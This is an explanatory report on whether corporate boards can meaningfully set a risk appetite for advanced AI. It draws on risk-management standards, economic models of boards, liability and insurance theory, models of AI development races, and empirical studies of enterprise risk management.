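# Can corporate boards meaningfully set a risk appetite for advanced AI?

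## What a risk appetite is and what would make one meaningful

A risk appetite is the total amount and the types of risk that a company is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. The company's board of directors approves it, usually in a document called a risk appetite statement. The practice is most developed in banking, where regulators have pressed for it since the 2008 financial crisis, but manufacturers, hospitals and universities write such statements too. The question now is whether boards can do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Some boards oversee companies that use AI, for instance to answer customers or screen loan applications. A few oversee the companies that train the most capable models, whose worst harms would fall on people with no connection to the company.

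The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2019) describe risk-taking as a necessity, "since seeking zero risk is prohibitively costly". A payment company that wanted no outages at all, for example, would have to stop updating its software. Writing down a risk appetite forces a company to choose how much risk to take, and of which kinds.

### What a board does

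In a typical large company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive and other senior managers run the business. According to the revised Principles of Corporate Governance (OECD, 2023), an international standard, the board's job is to guide strategy, monitor managers' performance, prevent conflicts of interest and oversee risk management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adds that directors can do this well only if they can exercise "objective and independent judgement". In some countries managers and outside directors sit on one board, while in others a supervisory board with no executives oversees the managers.

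Outside directors are independent largely because they do not work at the company, but that also makes them part-time. They have other jobs or board seats, meet several times a year, and learn most of what they know about the company from papers its managers write. The gap between what managers and directors know is called information asymmetry, and it affects almost everything a board tries to do about risk.

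The most widely used definitions of risk appetite come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 governments. Under those principles, the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draw up the appetite, and the directors approve it. COSO, a private American body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, describes a similar arrangement in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), with the board "reviewing, challenging, and concurring with management". So when people say that a board sets a risk appetite, they nearly always mean that it approves a draft by the people whose conduct the draft will restrict.

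Board approval can still have some value. At some financial institutions, senior managers approve the risk appetite statement and the board merely "receives" or "notes" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand the risk appetite better. It also told supervisors to check board minutes for evidence that directors had done more than "rubber stamp" a recommendation, which suggests that rubber-stamping is not rare.

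### The terms, and where the standards disagree

The outermost boundary is risk capacity. The FSB defines it as the most risk an institution can take on with its present resources before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements, exceeds what its systems and expertise can handle, or fails in its obligations to customers, shareholders and others. Risk appetite is the amount of risk within that capacity that the company is willing to bear. Risk limits divide the appetite into numbers for particular business units or categories of risk. The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the company is running at a given moment, taking into account what it expects to happen next. A board can compare the profile with the appetite to see whether the company is taking the amount of risk the board intended.

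The FSB deliberately left out the term "risk tolerance" because, as a footnote explains, authors use it with slightly different meanings. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a guide that COSO commissioned, defines tolerance as the acceptable variation around one specific objective. A lender in the guide wants loan losses of no more than 0.25% of its portfolio and expects significant remedial action if they pass 0.28%; the gap between the two figures is the tolerance. ISO, the international standards organisation, defined both terms in a 2009 vocabulary that iSystain's *Creating and Applying Risk Appetite Statements* quotes. Appetite is the risk an organisation is willing "to pursue or retain", while tolerance is its "readiness to bear the risk" that remains after it has taken precautions. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework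 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows ISO's usage.

One of these differences affects how much power boards have. In COSO's scheme, the board concurs with a broad appetite and management then sets the tolerances. A board could therefore agree to "low" risk without ever seeing the numerical limit that management applies. The FSB has no separate word for tolerance, but it requires the board-approved statement to set a maximum level for each material risk. That maximum is the more useful idea, and "risk tolerance" is a convenient name for it. It means the most the company will accept of a particular risk, stated so that people can recognise a breach.

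### A worked example: four hours of outage

For example, the board of a company that runs a payment service for shops might decide to accept at most four hours of unplanned outage in any 12 months and set a warning at two hours. The terms would then apply as follows.

| Term | In the payment company |
|---|---|
| Risk capacity | Ten hours in 12 months. Beyond that the largest shops may cancel their contracts, and the company would fail without them |
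| Risk appetite | Some unreliability, in return for frequent software updates and low fees; almost no risk to customers' money |
| Risk tolerance | Four hours in any 12 months |
| Risk limit | Two hours, at which the operations unit must escalate |
| Risk profile | 80 minutes of outage so far, plus 60 more that engineers expect from an ageing database |

Based on past outages alone, the company would be comfortably under its warning level. But the profile also includes expected outages, and 80 minutes plus 60 makes two hours and twenty minutes, so the head of operations should expect to cross the limit and should raise the matter now.

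The board also names who must act. At two hours, the head of operations tells the chief risk officer the same day and halts all non-urgent software releases until the team has found the cause. At four hours, the chief executive informs the board within a day, and releases stay halted until the directors decide what to do. They might pay for a second data centre or raise the tolerance to six hours. Raising it is legitimate if they do so openly and record their reasons. The arrangement prevents the company from gradually reaching six hours without anyone having decided to allow it.

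The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, has a real rule much like this one. It allows each critical system at a financial institution four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. In March 2023 DBS, the country's largest bank, had an outage of about ten hours, according to The Star's *Singapore regulator says latest DBS digital outage unacceptable* (2023). That one outage was two and a half times the 12-month allowance, and it came less than two years after another serious failure in November 2021. Warnings like the two-hour one suit risks that build up gradually. When the damage happens all at once, there may be too little time between the warning and the breach for anyone to do much.

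### The three lines model

Somebody has to count the minutes, and the operations team has an obvious reason to count them in its own favour. Most large companies deal with this through the three lines model, a way of dividing risk work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, maintains the model, and its *Statements of Position* include a new version from July 2026, written mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the first line as the managers who run the business and own its risks. The second line is the specialists who monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

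In the payment company, operations staff log each outage, the chief risk officer's team questions the log, and the auditors test whether both groups have done their jobs. The three lines are part of enterprise risk management (ERM), which means managing all of a company's risks under a single framework and reporting on them to the board.

The three lines are not always fully separate. The new version of the model lets the head of internal audit take on second-line duties if the company adds safeguards to keep auditors from assessing their own work. The company also pays the people in all three lines, which limits how much assurance they can give outsiders.

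### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

The payment company knows what an outage is, can count the minutes it lasts, and bears much of the loss itself. A company that uses AI is often in a similar position. If a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong answers about fees, the bank can sample conversations, estimate an error rate, refund the people affected and switch the chatbot off. The harm may be serious, but the bank can usually compensate for it, and its board can reason about it much as it does about fraud or downtime.

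AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have ordinary risks of this kind too. They also have severe risks, meaning harm to many people outside the company that is too large for the company to compensate, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The standard vocabulary fits these risks less well. The FSB's idea of capacity includes obligations to customers and other stakeholders, but in practice it depends on the institution's own resources. A company can lose no more than everything it has, while outsiders' losses are not limited to that amount. A developer also can't rely on the start of a catastrophe as its warning, so some developers tie their commitments to capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop.

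NIST points out that a developer often does not know how others will use its system, while a company that deploys the system may miss risks in its own use that the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently. A customer's board that relies on a supplier's safety figures therefore depends on managers who may not know how the supplier produced them.

### Five tests of a meaningful appetite

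Suppose a board approves the sentence "We have a low appetite for AI risk." A manager could not use it to decide which project to stop, and a year later the directors could not tell whether anyone had violated it. Rittenberg and Martens acknowledge that some organisations find words like "low" clear enough, but they call such statements vague and hard to implement.

A risk appetite stated in plain words can still be useful. One health care organisation in the guide describes its overall risk range as "low" and adds that reducing safety risks and meeting legal obligations take priority over its other objectives. That ranking, which the sentence about AI lacks, helps a manager decide what to do when safety and cost conflict.

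For a risk appetite to constrain a company, the board has to state it precisely, and someone has to be able to measure the risk. The measurements have to reach the board in a form it can trust. The company has to keep to the appetite even when that costs money. And whoever sets it has to be entitled to accept the risk.

Precision comes first because people will argue about whether a breach occurred only after the event, when they have a stake in the answer. Even "four hours of outage" leaves room for dispute about whether a service is down when one payment in five fails for an afternoon. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management*, Singapore's regulator has proposed to settle this for its own four-hour rule by expressly counting partial or intermittent disruption. "AI risk" is far vaguer than "outage". It could mean wrong answers, leaked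 data, discrimination, a lawsuit or a model that assists a cyberattack, and a company might reasonably want a different tolerance for each.

A statement can be precise and still be impossible to check. Rittenberg and Martens give an example of a quantitative tolerance in which a company wants the likelihood of computer failure to stay below 0.01%. They attach no period to the figure. If it means per year, the company should expect less than one failure in ten thousand years. No operating record could confirm that, so the company would be relying on a model of how its systems fail. Checking is even harder for AI. NIST notes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may not match real use, and that people can game the metrics. It also warns that failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low or that it is high. Statements without numbers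 can also be checkable, since the FSB accepts qualitative assessment of risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. It still wants limits that are not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective".

A company can have good measurements that never reach its directors in usable form. The people who hold them may have reasons to soften bad news, or each department may report separately so that nobody sees the whole. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells software for this work. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had not begun to combine their reporting or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature system. Wolters Kluwer has some interest in finding a problem its software addresses, and a company can inform its board well without combined reporting.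 Even so, the figures make it unsafe to assume that what directors are told reflects what the company as a whole knows. The FSB calls for an independent assessment, by internal auditors or outsiders, of whether the company is identifying and escalating breaches.

A limit is easy to keep until it conflicts with something the company wants to do. Suppose the payment company has used its two hours and the sales team has promised a large customer a new feature by Friday. If the company releases the feature anyway, the limit isn't constraining its decisions. The FSB tries to prepare for such conflicts by linking the appetite to pay, so that a manager who breaches a limit to earn more does not also collect a bonus for it. It also suggests that supervisors ask how the appetite has affected the institution's decisions. Any company could similarly be asked what it has turned down, delayed or shut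 off because of its risk appetite. Having no example proves little by itself, since nothing may have come close to the limit yet, but it would be harder to excuse after several years of rapid growth. Some tolerances are also loose by design. A maker of wood products in Rittenberg and Martens's guide aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets staff go 50% above that if cheaper materials save at least 10%. This may be a sensible trade for floorboards, and the company has at least written it down in advance, but a similar clause about severe risk would mean that an AI developer was willing to exceed its limit for enough money.

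The published guidance offers the least help on entitlement. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines came to less than the cost of compliance. They criticize the company for overlooking a larger danger to itself, that the government might close its operations. They say a risk appetite must consider shareholders' interests, and they profess no preference for any particular level of risk. The people most exposed were presumably the workers, and nothing suggests that anyone asked them whether they accepted the risk. An appetite for workplace injuries that was precise, well measured and strictly enforced would have passed every test except entitlement.

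Companies can reasonably impose some risk on outsiders, as carmakers and power stations do every day, but they generally have some form of permission. The people at risk have agreed to it, the company can compensate them, or a public authority has decided what level is acceptable. The payment company, for example, has its contracts with the shops. For severe risks from advanced AI, getting each person's consent is impracticable and compensation is by definition impossible, so permission would have to come from a public authority. NIST recognises that communities and policy makers, as well as companies, may shape what counts as tolerable, and it holds that where an AI system presents catastrophic risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks are manageable. But its framework is voluntary and prescribes no tolerance. Where the law sets no limit either, a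 developer's directors can decide how much of their shareholders' money to put at risk, but they have no comparable authority over everyone else's safety.

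## What economic theory predicts about boards and risk

Directors could still protect outsiders from severe risks if they knew what their managers were doing and had a reason to stop them. Economists have studied both conditions using simplified mathematical models of people with specified aims and knowledge. The models of what directors know come from research on corporate boards, and most of the models of why a company might accept too much risk come from the economics of accidents.

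### Why a tougher board may know less

Directors advise the chief executive and also monitor them, which in these models means being ready to take over a decision. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) shows how the two jobs can conflict.

In this model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns which group of possible projects deserves attention and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors have time to investigate only one group, so their expertise is wasted unless they find out which one matters. Next, they choose how hard to monitor, which sets their chance of taking over the decision. If they don't take over, they give advice and the chief executive decides. The chief executive wants a somewhat different project from the one best for shareholders, and also values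 being in charge for its own sake.

A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, but also makes the directors more likely to intervene. The more independent the directors are, the larger this increase. Suppose better advice is worth 3 units to the chief executive and keeping control is worth 20. If sharing raises a friendly board's chance of intervening by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 2 units, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive shares the information. With a more independent board, the chance might rise by 20 points, making the expected loss 4 units, and the chief executive would withhold it.

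More generally, let V be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, v the uncertainty that remains after advice, and b the value of control. When b is larger than v, the chief executive shares the information with the board only if the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most (V − v) / (v × (b − v)). Above that level, the chief executive shares nothing. If the formula gives 1 or more, the chief executive shares everything even with a fully independent board.

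Shareholders do best with a fully independent board when the chief executive cares little about control. When the chief executive cares more, they do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive will keep sharing information with it. If the chief executive values control enough, the board would have to be too friendly to get that information, and shareholders do better with an independent board that the chief executive keeps uninformed. The exception is when the chief executive is nearly always the only one with the information. Shareholders then do best with a board friendly enough to hear it, however friendly that has to be. This exception seems to fit a company training advanced AI models fairly well. But the economic model includes only gains to shareholders, and a board friendly enough to hear everything may not be willing to enforce a limit.

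Adams and Ferreira assume in a footnote that directors cannot punish a chief executive for staying silent, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. A risk appetite partly solves this problem, because once the payment company's board has asked for the minutes of outage, managers cannot leave the figure out without someone noticing. It does not help with dangers that nobody thought to include.

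Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two jobs between two boards, as Germany does. The chief executive can then speak freely to the board that advises, while the supervisory board stays fully independent. But the supervisory board may still learn little, and the paper quotes a description of the information German supervisors receive as "sparse". In countries with single boards, an audit committee can play a similar role. The other remedy is better disclosure, such as the American rule that executives certify their accounts. Directors then depend less on what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

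### Letting managers decide, under a cap

*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models a company whose best scale depends partly on what managers know and partly on what outside directors can learn with effort. Profit falls with the square of the gap between the chosen scale and the best one. Managers want the company to be larger than is good for its owners, so directors cannot fully trust what managers report. Whichever group controls the board can choose the scale itself or delegate the choice to the other group.

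Suppose the best size for a new data centre is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 units, and only the managers know what it is. The company loses $1 million times the square of any error in size. Directors who decide for themselves will choose 6 units and lose $12 million on average. Managers who always build 3 units too many lose $9 million, so the directors should let them decide. If the managers always build 4 too many, they lose $16 million, and the directors do better by choosing 6 themselves. Asking the managers for the best size would not help, because with a bias this large they would exaggerate and the directors would learn nothing.

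Directors can also let managers choose the size up to a limit. Harris and Raviv recommend this in a footnote for directors with no information of their own. If managers overbuild by 3, a cap of 9 units cuts the average loss from $9 million to $6 million. If they overbuild by 4, a cap of 8 units brings it to about $8.9 million, which is lower than under either the managers' free choice or the directors' guess. The directors can set the cap without knowing the right size, as long as they know the range of possible sizes and roughly how far the managers' wishes differ from the owners'.

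Research on delegation provides by far the best theoretical case for risk limits. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies how someone can commit in advance to a set of decisions that an informed but biased agent may make. It shows that a simple range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. The commitment is essential because if managers can have the limit raised whenever they report unusual conditions, directors are again relying on claims they cannot check. Directors also need a believable range to start from, which is easier to find for data centres than for the harm a new model might do.

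Harris and Raviv find that shareholders usually do better with outside directors in control of the board when the managers' bias is large compared with the importance of either side's information. Managers should have control when their information is so important that outside directors would hand them every decision anyway, which requires it to matter more than six times as much as the outsiders' information. Adding outside directors also has a drawback, because each of them relies on the others to study the issues.

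Harris and Raviv also describe work by Gillette and colleagues (2003) on outside directors who have no information but can veto projects. Managers want every project approved, and the average project loses money. In the two stable outcomes, either the directors veto everything or only the profitable projects go through. Participants in laboratory experiments reached the better outcome in the vast majority of cases. An uninformed board can therefore be useful if it rejects projects by default. Harris and Raviv suspect that directors would approve everything if the average project made money. A board that has watched one AI model after another sell well could easily do the same.

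### Part-time directors in very large companies

Directors in these models face a single decision, but real boards face hundreds. In *Are boards designed to fail?* (2016), a review of almost 300 research articles, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and Andrus doubt that boards can keep up. They treat directors as people who must obtain, process and share information, and examine what hinders them even when they are qualified and motivated.

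*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016), by three of the reviewers, uses General Electric as an example. In 2015 the company had revenues of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aviation to finance, and its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings. The article lists ten barriers to monitoring, including directors' other jobs, unfamiliar industries, habits of deference and chief executives who influence both the agenda and the choice of directors. Adding directors makes a board harder to coordinate and its members feel less responsible, and holding more meetings is difficult for directors who are working executives. *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (Conversable Economist, 2016) quotes the reviewers' conclusions that some firms may be "too big to monitor" and that failures often come from these barriers, not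 from lazy directors.

Boards have gained little capacity over the past decade. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) reports that the average board of a large American company had 10.8 members in 2024, the same as in 2015. It met 7.7 times a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and committees also met slightly less often. Over the same period, regulators and investors have given boards cybersecurity, climate and now AI to oversee. These unfamiliar subjects take extra time because directors invite managers and outside experts to explain them. Practitioners reply that boards now do more of their work between formal meetings, and several directors interviewed for the paper agreed. Public figures do not capture that work. Shapira and colleagues argue that regulators should tell companies how to behave and stop specifying what boards must discuss. This counts against requiring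 every board to write an AI risk appetite, since directors would have less time for their other work.

The reviewers are pessimistic about continuous monitoring, but they think boards can give good advice and can concentrate for short periods, for example on an acquisition or on replacing the chief executive. Approving a risk appetite and responding to a breach are tasks of that kind. With triggers set in advance, directors can leave daily measurement to others and give their full attention when a measurement reaches a trigger.

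Directors also do not need to match the managers' expertise to have someone check the managers' claims. Conversable Economist lists auditors, lenders, regulators, unions and the financial press as monitors who could do more of this work. A board can also hire specialists who report to it directly. The directors then have to judge whether the specialists are competent, whether they saw what they needed and whether managers chose the questions. These judgments are hard, but they do not require advanced training in machine learning.

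Replacing the chief executive is the board's greatest power, but a clumsy one. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in a magazine for directors that formally outvoting a chief executive "is tantamount to firing the CEO". A director who wants one model release delayed by a month may not want to fire the chief executive. In a model by Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), which Harris and Raviv summarise, a chief executive who has performed well can also use that record to make the board less independent, which weakens its power to replace them. An AI developer whose models are improving quickly is likely to have a chief executive with such a record.

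### What shareholders can lose, and what everyone else can

In all of these models, a good board is one that serves shareholders well. Suppose a board has solved its information problem and does exactly what shareholders would want. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put into the company. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes what happens when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

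In his model, a risk-neutral company goes ahead when its gain exceeds the cost of its precautions plus the probability of an accident multiplied by its own assets. For society, the last term should be the probability multiplied by the whole harm. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a project that would gain it $1 billion and might cause $1 trillion of harm. Leaving other costs aside, shareholders break even at a 10% chance of disaster, since 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion, while society breaks even at 0.1%.

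| Chance of disaster | Expected result for shareholders | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Gain of $995 million | Gain of $500 million |
| 1% | Gain of $900 million | Loss of $9 billion |
| 12% | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $119 billion |

Directors who serve their shareholders faithfully will approve a project that is bad for society if its risk is between 0.1% and 10%. Better information would help them apply their threshold more accurately, but the threshold would still be too high for society.

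The figures depend on generous simplifications, including that the company captures the project's whole benefit. If customers and others gained a further $9 billion, society's break-even chance would rise to 1%. A richer company has more to lose, so one worth $500 billion would break even at 0.2%. The gap between the company's and society's break-even chances is therefore widest for small developers and for harms far greater than the value of even the largest ones. Investors who own shares across the whole market would also lose on their other holdings, but a director focused on one company's share price may not take that into account.

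Limited liability affects precautions as well as the choice of projects. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% and an $80 million safety programme would halve it, saving society $5 billion on average. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the programme reduces the company's own expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, which is less than the programme costs. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing, so the programme would save it the full $100 million, which is more than the programme costs. Shavell concludes that negligence rules give poorly funded companies a stronger incentive to be careful. But the court has to know what proper care is, and a careful company still pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it may take on too many dangerous projects.

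### What might narrow the gap

Reputation, the usual first reply, gives directors a reason to prevent moderate accidents but adds little for the largest disasters. A company that harms people loses customers, staff and investors, often long before a court orders it to pay, which makes moderate accidents more expensive. In the largest disasters, the $10 billion that shareholders can lose already includes everything they expect to earn from the company's good name.

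Insurance can do more if companies must buy it. They have little reason to buy it voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. When insurance is compulsory, the premium makes the expected harm a cost to the company. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements tend to improve precautions when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. That condition may be hard to meet for advanced AI, because there is little agreement on how to measure the risk.

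Insurers can also sell only a limited amount of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of. If the company in the example had to buy that much cover at a fair price, it would pay the premium and still risk losing its own $10 billion. Its break-even chance would drop from 10% to about 3.3%, which is still 33 times society's figure. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, modelled on nuclear power, with strict but limited liability. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter rules, but does not regard any of this as a substitute for regulation. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, which can deter people who would otherwise risk only a company's money.

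Directors may care about other people. Many American states let them consider employees, communities and the environment, and a public benefit corporation requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Either arrangement lets a board refuse the project at a 1% risk, but neither specifies how much weight to give outsiders, and shareholders usually still elect the directors. In the first model in this section, a board whose aims differ more from the chief executive's has more reason to intervene, which gives a chief executive who values control more reason to withhold information. A conscientious board would therefore need sources of information that do not depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

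### How rivals change a board's appetite

The calculation changes if the company has a rival of the same value, whichever company runs the project first keeps the $1 billion, and a disaster would destroy both. At a 12% chance of disaster, a company on its own would refuse, because it would expect to lose $200 million. But if its directors are sure that the rival will go ahead, refusing exposes the company to the same disaster without the gain, an expected loss of $1.2 billion, so they do better to go first. If each company trusted the other to hold back, both would refuse and neither would lose anything. The directors' belief about a competitor can therefore remove the shareholders' own limit of 10%, which was already far too high for everyone else.

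*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a fuller version, in which two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the results of a game of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh (2026): firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down together. A board might therefore want to know what it can verify about its rivals before deciding what risk to accept. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the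 frontier", or slowing development so safety work can catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. The models help explain why executives might sincerely want a joint slowdown but still not slow down alone.

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Competition may therefore give a company that uses AI a reason to be careful, at least about faults that its customers notice. The provider's position is closer to that of the developers in the race models.

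### How far the models can be trusted

Theories of races usually rely on simplifying assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, models two identical competitors who learn about safety at a fixed rate, but acknowledges that a real race may have more participants, who can choose how much to spend on safety. Being behind may also affect how much risk a competitor takes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. If companies behave the same way, the developer that is losing will be the most tempted to exceed its risk appetite. The participants had no board to answer to, however, so companies may behave differently.

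Theories about boards are also hard to test. Adams and Ferreira concede that how much managers tell their directors would be difficult to observe. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, in a survey of research on boards, point out that companies choose directors for reasons related to the company's performance. A link between independent boards and low profits might mean that independence reduces profits, or that struggling companies appoint independent directors. Many studies therefore measure a mixture of how companies select directors and what those directors achieve.

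The gap between the two break-even points is more certain, because it follows from arithmetic. If the possible harm is a hundred times the company's value, and the company captures all the benefit, shareholders will accept a hundred times the risk that society would. But no model gives the probability of disaster. If managers put it at 0.05%, and they were right, the board could approve the project on behalf of both its shareholders and everyone else.

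## Statistical studies of enterprise risk management

Theoretical models cannot show what happens when a real company hires a chief risk officer or approves a risk appetite, so economists have looked for the effects of enterprise risk management (ERM) in company data, mostly from insurers and banks. Some have studied whether companies with ERM are worth more, and others whether they are less risky. Very few have studied risk appetites on their own, so most of the evidence is about ERM as a whole.

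### Are companies with ERM worth more?

In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) searched public documents for signs that US insurers were using ERM, then compared the market values of insurers with and without it. They used Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Insurers with ERM had a Q about 20% higher, even after Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to allow for insurers choosing whether to adopt ERM.

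That is a very large effect. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of assets, $8 billion of liabilities and shares worth $2 billion, so that its Q is 1. To raise Q to 1.2, its shares would have to be worth $4 billion. A risk management programme seems very unlikely to double the value of a company's shares. The insurers with ERM were probably already better companies in ways the comparison did not control for.

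Other researchers have measured ERM differently. *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2011) and a study by Bohnert, Gatzert and colleagues (2018) used ratings of insurers' risk management by the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* (Farrell and Gallagher, 2015) used scores from the Risk and Insurance Management Society, a professional association. Pagach and Warr looked at companies that hired a chief risk officer, according to a summary of their research by SMU, a university in Texas.

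| Study | Companies | Sign of ERM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and Liebenberg | US insurers | Evidence in public documents | Q about 20% higher |
| Bohnert and colleagues | European insurers | High rating from Standard & Poor's | Q about 6.5% higher |
| Farrell and Gallagher | Companies scored between 2006 and 2011 | Mature level on a five-point scale | Q about 25% higher |
| McShane and colleagues | Insurers | Each step up the Standard & Poor's ratings | Value rises with better traditional risk management, with no further gain from ERM |
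| Pagach and Warr | 106 companies | Announcement of a new chief risk officer | Little change on most measures; steadier earnings at some companies |

Traditional risk management handles each kind of risk separately. McShane and colleagues' result suggests that investors value doing this well but see no further benefit in bringing all the risks together. A risk appetite depends most on that last step, because directors cannot compare the company's total risk with its appetite until someone has added up the risks. Farrell and Gallagher did find gains at the mature end of their scale, and the engagement of senior executives was among the aspects that mattered most. Pagach and Warr's result was disappointing, but they acknowledge that their tests may have been too weak to detect a real benefit.

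Reviews of the field suggest that published studies favour ERM on balance, at least on value and performance. Zheng, Hafizuddin-Syah and colleagues, in *Mapping the influence of enterprise risk management*, examined 135 documents, including 27 articles they judged to be of high quality, and concluded that ERM improves company performance, especially once it is mature. *From Risk to Value*, a review of 79 empirical studies from 2000 to 2024, finds that since 2016 the research has mainly concerned developing economies. But if most of the studies compare companies that chose ERM with companies that did not, reviewing more of them won't remove the selection bias. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results than null ones.

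### Why the results disagree

Researchers can rarely see whether a company practises ERM, so they look for a visible sign that usually accompanies it. Pagach and Warr used the hiring of a chief risk officer because companies disclose little else about ERM. In a 2015 study of insurers, Grace, Leverty, Phillips and Shimpi point out that this measure can mislead. The new officer may be replacing an earlier one, may have only a new title, or may not be using ERM. A company can also appoint a chief risk officer without announcing it.

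The 2022 article *The Relationship Between Chief Risk Officer Expertise, ERM Quality, and Firm Performance* also raises the possibility that companies create chief risk officer posts as "window dressing" for regulators and investors. Researchers can look for ERM in companies' reports instead, but a company may practise ERM without disclosing it, as Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025) note in *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*. They read the reports of 648 companies between 2004 and 2014 and found that those with ERM had steadier cash flows and share returns. Some of the companies they counted as having no ERM may have had it, which would make its effect look smaller.

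Companies also choose whether to adopt ERM, and their reasons can bias the comparison in either direction. Well-run companies may adopt it sooner, which would make the benefits of good management look like benefits of ERM. But Pagach and Warr found that banks with less capital to absorb losses were more likely to adopt it, as were companies whose chief executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price. If the companies most in need of ERM adopt it first, a simple comparison will understate its benefits.

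A company can also become more valuable without making anyone safer. Because of limited liability, a project can be good for shareholders and very bad for everyone else. A risk management system that helped a company find and approve such projects would look successful in a study that used Tobin's Q.

### Risk managers' authority

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied risk directly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013. Their sample was 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. In 2007 these companies held 78% of the assets in the US banking system.

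Ellul and Yerramilli gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based on six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board committee responsible for risk had an independent member who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

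They then calculated each bank's tail risk, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. The average across all banks was 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. For an average bank, that would reduce the loss on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanent difference between banks, such as a cautious culture, cannot explain it.

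Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis, with fewer bad loans, higher profits and tail risk about 11% lower. They also appeared to have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant when Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more flexibly for bank size. The direct evidence that strong risk managers kept their banks out of the worst investments is therefore weaker than the evidence that their banks did better in the crisis.

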